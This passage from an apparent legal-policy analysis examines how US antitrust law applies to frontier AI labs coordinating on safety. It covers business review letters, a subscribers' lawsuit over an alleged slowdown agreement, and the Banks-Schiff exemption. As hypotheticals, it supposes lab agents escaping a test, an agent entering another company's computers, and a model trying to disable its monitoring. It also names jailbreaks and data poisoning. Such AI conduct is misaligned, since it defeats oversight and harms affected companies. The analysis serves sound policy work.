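Next, the labs agree that none of them will release a model until the nonprofit approves it. They keep their release dates private, which fixes the earlier problem with the calendar. The nonprofit's staff are scientists who own no shares in any lab, and they reject only models they consider too dangerous.

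The plan now breaks the condition that each company decides for itself how to use the information. The nonprofit can make that decision only because four competitors agreed to obey it. Independent experts in the patent pools decided which patents were essential, but they could not stop a patent owner from licensing its invention outside the pool or a manufacturer from selling televisions. The veto also falls outside the 1993 Act's protection if it restricts how members distribute their products.

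The labs would improve their chances by limiting the veto to models that fail a published test, capping each delay at 30 days and allowing appeals. They could then use Lawrence's argument that the pause makes a safer product possible. But the Division's earlier letters on hazards don't support a power to block sales, so the labs would be asking it to accept a new argument about output.

If the nonprofit only published its warning, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because Lab C could still release the model and its customers could decide whether to buy it. But the model could harm people who never had that choice. Reliably preventing this would require someone with the power to block the release whether or not C had agreed. Under Felstead's analysis, the labs could safely obey a law that blocked it.

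## What would a request from frontier labs face now?

No frontier lab or industry body appears to have asked the Division for a business review letter on AI safety. On September 17, 2026, five days after Amodei published his call to slow AI development, Stanley Woodward said that no lab had contacted his office about the issue. Woodward is the Justice Department's third-ranking official and currently runs the Division. Mondaq quoted him as saying that if anyone at a frontier lab wanted to discuss a concern, "they would get a meeting". The Argentine news site Perfil reported that the administration was considering updating the 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information to deal with new threats from AI.

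*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on October 7 that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. But the Division can't grant an exemption, and asking for one doesn't start a business review.

A lab could also have filed a request without the public knowing, because the Division publishes a request only when it answers. If a lab filed on September 18 and waited 145 days, the median for the four standards and patent reviews, it would get its answer on February 10, 2027. The Division doesn't seem to have published any letter under the reopened programme yet, so applicants have no recent example to copy.

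Assefi, the second person to run the Division since the start of 2026, said at a Semafor event in April that he was open to "creative solutions" for AI companies that want to work together. He no longer leads the Division, so labs that were counting on that remark would have to persuade someone else. On July 21, President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead it, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). If the Senate confirms him, Candeub will be the Division's fourth leader this year.

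### What the labs say they need

OpenAI says it doesn't need permission for its current safety work with other labs. Chris Lehane, its global policy chief, said on September 15 that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver and compared the work to airlines helping one another with safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also written that the company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation.

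Anthropic wants a limited exemption. Huamani reported that Amodei wrote that the government would not have to take part in the labs' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller describes this as a waiver for discussing joint limits on the pace of development. The waiver might be narrow in covering only one subject, but that subject carries more antitrust risk than anything else the labs might discuss.

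The two companies may disagree less than they seem to, because they are probably talking about different things. Lehane was defending the current talks, which Asianet Newsable describes as apparently focused on safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow development. A lab can reasonably think that current law lets it tell a rival about a security flaw, but that it would need a new law before agreeing to delay a model.

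Even on information sharing, the labs have not always been as confident as Lehane. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure how much they could lawfully tell one another about adversarial distillation, in which someone copies a model by training another model on its outputs, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations*. In 2023, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination existing antitrust laws allow. A business review letter could answer that question for a specific plan, but it could not provide the waiver that Amodei now wants.

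### How officials have responded

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, thinks regulation combined with an antitrust exemption would protect the largest AI companies from challengers. New rules can be expensive to follow, which may keep smaller competitors out, and an exemption could then let the remaining companies cooperate. "All of my alarm bells go off," he said at Georgetown University on September 15, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. He added that this was his personal opinion and that the President would set the government's AI policy.

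This objection doesn't apply directly to a business review letter, which leaves the antitrust laws in force and imposes no rules on anyone else. But the FTC has to clear a review before the Division's staff can start, and Ferguson would know that the applicants had recently asked for much more. Labs might do better to request a letter about sharing incident reports without mentioning pacing, as long as they have no understanding with each other about pacing. If they have one that relates to the plan, they must disclose it.

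Two officials from the Biden administration also oppose a special exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, wrote that AI companies have no exemption from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security doesn't require an exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work." According to Mondaq, Woodward likewise suggested that the current framework leaves room for companies to coordinate on safety.

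So officials from both parties think that some safety cooperation is already legal, but none of them has said which plans qualify. In mid-September a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A detailed request letter would give them that information. A lab might still prefer to meet informally with Woodward, because it could describe a plan in general terms and hear his concerns before deciding whether to file, but it could not rely on anything he said in the meeting.

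### Is the cooperation still only proposed?

The procedure covers only proposed conduct, and the labs are already cooperating in some ways. According to Lehane, three of them had been working together for weeks by mid-September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025. The Division could refuse to review either arrangement because it is already under way.

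Whether the recent talks count as conduct already begun depends on what happened in them. Suppose safety engineers from three labs met four times to discuss which incidents to report to each other, and wrote a draft set of rules. That is negotiation, which the labs can do before they apply. But suppose that at the third meeting one engineer explained how his lab's agents had escaped from a test, and the other two labs then fixed the same weakness. The labs have then begun exchanging incident reports, even if nobody has signed the rules.

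The labs could stop exchanging reports until the Division answers. This would make the plan look more like a proposal, but they would go months without warnings they now get. That would make AI less safe, which is at odds with the request's purpose of improving safety.

The labs could also ask only about an addition to their existing arrangement. The Division accepted Avanci's 5G patent pool as proposed conduct while Avanci was already running a 4G pool. The labs might similarly ask about sending warnings through an independent nonprofit or admitting developers from outside the Forum. They would still have to describe the current exchange as background, and the Division could have concerns about that too.

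Labs would have to describe the talks carefully because subscribers filed a lawsuit in September. If a request letter reads "the parties have agreed to coordinate on safety", the subscribers' lawyers will probably quote it. If the labs write that they have agreed on nothing, the Division may conclude that it has nothing specific to review. A better request would state exactly what each lab still decides alone and what they have agreed on, such as the format of an incident report and who receives it.

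### Should the labs apply through the Frontier Model Forum?

In many earlier requests, an industry body asked about a plan for its members. The Frontier Model Forum could do the same. In May 2026 it published a brief on sharing information and responding to incidents, which could supply some of the definitions a request would need.

However, only the parties that join a request can rely on the answer, so the safest course is for the Forum and every participating lab to sign. Every signatory would then have to make full disclosure, so a joint request from six labs might require searching the files of all six.

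The Forum also doesn't include every company that might want to take part. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, now a defendant in the subscribers' lawsuit, isn't on Felstead's list of members in 2025, although Musk publicly supported Amodei's proposals. If SpaceXAI joined the exchange later, it would need its own letter.

One lab could apply alone, but it would struggle to describe its rivals' commitments without their documents. Applying alone makes sense only if a lab wants to find out whether it can safely take part and doesn't mind going first.

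An independent organisation could apply instead, as CyberPoint did before it launched TruSTAR. The labs would then probably hand over fewer of their own documents, though the Division could still ask for them. The labs would have no letter of their own, but the organiser's might be enough for a low-risk exchange of technical warnings. Labs that wanted to test one another's unreleased models would have more reason to sign the request themselves.

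Labs that apply together should also avoid sharing confidential information with each other while they prepare the request. The Division may want to know about each lab's products, customers and plans. Circulating those details in a shared draft could create the problem that the exchange's rules are meant to prevent. Each lab's outside lawyers could send its confidential material directly to the Division and share only the description of the proposed exchange with the other applicants.

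### What about developers outside the request?

Smaller developers have already complained about being left out. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" cannot write the rules for AI. He was criticising the proposed waiver, but he could make a similar complaint about a business review letter that let the largest labs design an exchange for themselves.

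The Division's staff can interview competitors, so they could call Cohere during the review. Opening the exchange to any developer that met published security requirements would help the labs prepare for a complaint about exclusion, as long as small companies could afford the fee.

A Chinese developer that met those requirements would test this rule. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by distillation. American labs would be reluctant to send reports of their weaknesses to a company they suspected of such copying, and the administration would probably object if they did. But if the labs could exclude any company they called suspicious, they could also exclude an unwelcome American competitor.

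TruSTAR's condition that members be in good standing with the government would be useful for AI labs too, because it doesn't depend on whether existing members approve of an applicant. An outside body could apply the rule and explain each rejection to the developer.

Anthropic faced questions about access earlier in the year. When it announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, it gave a preview to companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft so that they could strengthen their defences. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research and advocacy group, cites a warning that this coalition, called Project Glasswing, could violate Section 1. A company left out may have to defend itself with worse tools than its competitors have, though there may be good reasons to give a dangerous tool to only a few companies at first. A request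 about a similar project would need to explain how the organiser chose the participants.

### How to describe a vulnerability that others can read about

The request letter will become public, and the supporting information may too. This is awkward for labs because the best evidence that an exchange is useful is a real vulnerability, which attackers could exploit.

The request letter doesn't need to include a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). In the security letters, the Division mostly examined what kind of information members would share. The Forum's May brief defines a category of information called "vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws," which includes jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the material a model learns from. A lab could therefore write that reports will describe how a jailbreak works, which models it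 affects and how to block it.

If staff want a sample, the labs could send a report on a flaw that every affected developer has fixed. They might still need to ask the Division to withhold it from the public, because an old jailbreak can sometimes give an attacker an idea for a new one, and models already downloaded may never get the fix. A made-up report would be safer to publish, but staff could reasonably wonder whether real reports would also be free of commercial information.

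Labs can keep the details of a particular flaw from the public, but they should state exactly which categories of information they will share and which they will leave out. The Division declined to state its intentions about IPXI's patent exchange because it did not know which patents the company would sell. A request to share "safety-relevant information" could fail for the same reason, since a rival's release date is arguably relevant to safety too.

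Training methods could be hard to leave out of the reports, because they may explain why a model misbehaved. If an independent body edits the reports, the labs could include in their request both the full version of a sample report, which the body receives, and the shorter version that goes to the other labs. Staff could then see how much the editing removes.

### Documents in the government's hands

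The Division can keep what applicants send and use it for other government purposes, even if they withdraw the request. This matters more to AI labs than to most applicants because the government is watching them so closely. The FTC has inquiries into AI companies under way, and it may eventually read any frank account of safety failures that a lab sends the Division.

The Justice Department has also organised itself to bring more AI cases. On November 5 it announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate enforcement across the department. Woodward is one of its two leaders, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). He therefore helps decide how the department enforces the law against AI companies, including the labs he invited to see him.

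On December 3 the department published guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' controls over AI. It emphasised continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on what systems can do without a person. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department promised not to act as a "general regulator" of AI but said it would investigate and prosecute misconduct.

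An incident report could contain evidence about all of these controls. For example, a lab might enclose a report on how one of its agents got into another company's computers, to show why it wants to warn its rivals. A prosecutor could use the same report to find out who was monitoring the agent and whether anyone had tested the limits on it. The Division's record of not prosecuting applicants who make full disclosure presumably covers only the plan they asked about, not a separate offence that the documents reveal.

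Some documents carry little risk. Labs have published some of their own failures, and the government may already have much of the rest. A lab also loses little by volunteering a report that an agency can demand anyway. The main danger comes from internal material that nobody outside the lab has seen, such as messages in which engineers argue about whether to release a model.

A lab can reduce the risk by requesting a letter about a narrow plan. If it asks only about sharing reports of jailbreaks, it has less reason to include its plans for the next model or a history of its accidents. But it can't leave out relevant facts just because they are embarrassing. If its lawyers think a full account would expose it to serious legal trouble, it probably shouldn't apply until they have dealt with the problem.

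### The subscribers' lawsuit

Even a favourable letter would leave the labs exposed to private lawsuits, and they already face one. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this reduces the value of their subscriptions.

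The subscribers say that most of the coordination happened in public on September 12. Amodei published his essay that day, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded with support. The subscribers also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several labs, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They say it shows that the companies had begun to coordinate months earlier, as Huamani reported.

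The subscribers object to a private agreement between companies, which they call a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Limiting the case this way is sensible because it would be hard to persuade a judge that a company must release a model it considers dangerous.

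#### How strong is the case?

The subscribers first have to show that there was an agreement. Four executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily promised one another anything, and each could have kept training models as fast as before. The July statement is also ambiguous. Its signers called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, which they would have had less need to do if they thought they could safely agree on a slowdown among themselves.

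But companies can reach an agreement without a signed contract, and private messages could change how the public statements look. If, for example, Altman had written to Amodei on September 11, "We'll hold our next model until spring if you do," his public support the next day would look like confirmation of a deal. Lehane said that three of the companies had been talking for weeks, so the subscribers have an obvious place to look for such messages, even if the talks were only about safety.

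The AI subscribers also have to show that the agreement harmed them. Another federal judge, Rita Lin, recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's agreements to be the default search engine had held back innovation. According to Legal 500, the consumers had offered no evidence that better search options would have existed without the agreements. The AI subscribers could have a similar problem, because they need evidence that better models would have reached them sooner. A document showing that a lab postponed a finished model because its rivals had agreed to wait would be much stronger evidence than an essay.

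If plaintiffs proved harm, the damages could be large. Suppose a jury found that a slowdown made each subscription worth $2 less per month for six months, and that 10 million people were in the class. Their loss would be $120 million, and antitrust law would triple it to $360 million.

The case is still at an early stage, and the court does not appear to have ruled on whether the alleged agreement existed or was illegal. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, a private procedure that companies often require in their terms of service. The subscribers opposed this on October 27 (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By November 16, the judge had refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

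#### What a letter would change

A letter could not resolve this case because it would concern a future plan, while the subscribers are suing over what they say the companies agreed in September or earlier. If the labs got a favourable letter about incident reports, the subscribers could also answer that their lawsuit is about something else.

A letter might help a lab defend against a later lawsuit. Courts can treat an agency's guidance as persuasive, according to Mondaq, and the lab could use the letter to show that its information exchange with rivals had a safety purpose and left out commercial plans. That would be useful if plaintiffs tried to infer a secret agreement from the exchange.

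Two recent hotel-pricing cases suggest why the contents of the exchange matter. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino-hotels because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that the hotels shared current, private data on prices and occupancy through the same software. The year before, a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. The software in that case combined each hotel's own data with competitors' public prices and did not pool the hotels' private data, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Ninth Circuit rulings bind the court where the AI subscribers filed. A lab that keeps rivals' private commercial information out of a safety exchange can more easily compare itself to the Las Vegas hotels.

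A request can also hurt the labs in a lawsuit. If they asked about a pacing agreement and the Division declined to state its enforcement intentions, the subscribers could tell the judge that even the government would not call the agreement acceptable. Until the court decides more of the case, lawyers for the four defendants will probably be nervous about any request that mentions the pace of development.

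### Asking for guidance instead

Labs could avoid many of these problems if the agencies published general guidance on AI safety cooperation. The most common answer on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel in November 2026 was that labs need no exemption but guidance would help.

Some panel members thought business review letters could provide it. One called a letter "well suited to the issue" but wished for more confidence in today's agencies. Another wanted "prompt (!)" replies from the Division and the FTC. A third preferred guidance to an exemption because the agencies can change guidance more easily as technology develops. The same member warned the agencies not to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. The Chamber chose the contributors and did not say how many held each view, so the panel is better evidence of the arguments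 than of how common they are among antitrust lawyers.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute proposed in May that the agencies' new collaboration guidelines include a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security. It also wants the agencies to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement, which concentrates on technical items such as threat signatures. The Forum's examples go beyond such items. A report that a model reveals private data after a certain kind of prompt, for instance, may not contain a signature or an internet address, but other labs could use it in much the same way.

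Its proposal is less convincing when it extends the safe harbour to hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as facts. These can be dangerous, for example when a doctor relies on one, but labs also compete on accuracy. Labs could share a way to reduce hallucinations without sharing the error rates of unreleased models, and a safe harbour should probably treat the two differently.

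The International Center for Law & Economics wants the agencies to restore the 20 percent safety zone and add a 25 percent zone for joint research. Companies that grew past the limit would have two years to adjust. These zones would help a group of small developers but not OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose combined share of a market for advanced AI models is probably well over 25 percent. The center's other proposal, a safe harbour for sharing information about cyber threats, would be more useful to them because the reason for protecting that work doesn't depend on the members being small.

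Woodward's possible update to the 2014 statement could arrive before any letter, or it might never appear. Labs that wait for it avoid the disclosure and publicity that come with a request. But general guidance would probably use easy examples, as the 2014 statement did, and leave labs unsure about harder plans such as testing unreleased models. A lab with such a plan might still want a letter, though the guidance would make the request easier to write.

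### The Banks-Schiff proposal

Congress could make a request unnecessary for some kinds of information. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies. According to NDTV Profit, it would let them share information about three subjects:

- loss of control over AI systems;
- cyber or biological threats;
- attempts by Chinese companies to extract data from American ones.

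Exempting the first subject would fill a gap in the 2015 cybersecurity law, which may not cover an AI model that behaves dangerously without anyone attacking it. If a lab's agents escaped from a test, the lab could warn its rivals the same day. The exemption would also protect the lab from private lawsuits over that warning, which a business review letter can't do.

The third subject is more likely to cause trouble, because labs that discuss which customers they suspect of copying may go on to organise a boycott. An exemption for sharing information would not necessarily cover a boycott, and an innocent customer who lost access to every lab's models would have good reason to sue.

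As reporters have described it, the proposal would not protect a pacing agreement either. Lab C could tell Lab D that its own model had tried to disable the model's monitoring, but the exemption would not cover the two labs if they then agreed to stop training for three months.

By mid-September the senators' proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to a Bloomberg report, repeated by Asianet Newsable, that cited a person familiar with the matter. This probably improved its chances, because Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year, while many separate bills never get a vote. But negotiators could still remove or rewrite the exemption before the final vote.

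It also had opponents in the Senate. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an antitrust exemption, Huamani reported. He might accept a law covering only warnings about dangerous models, but its supporters would have to convince him that the companies could not use it to agree on anything else.
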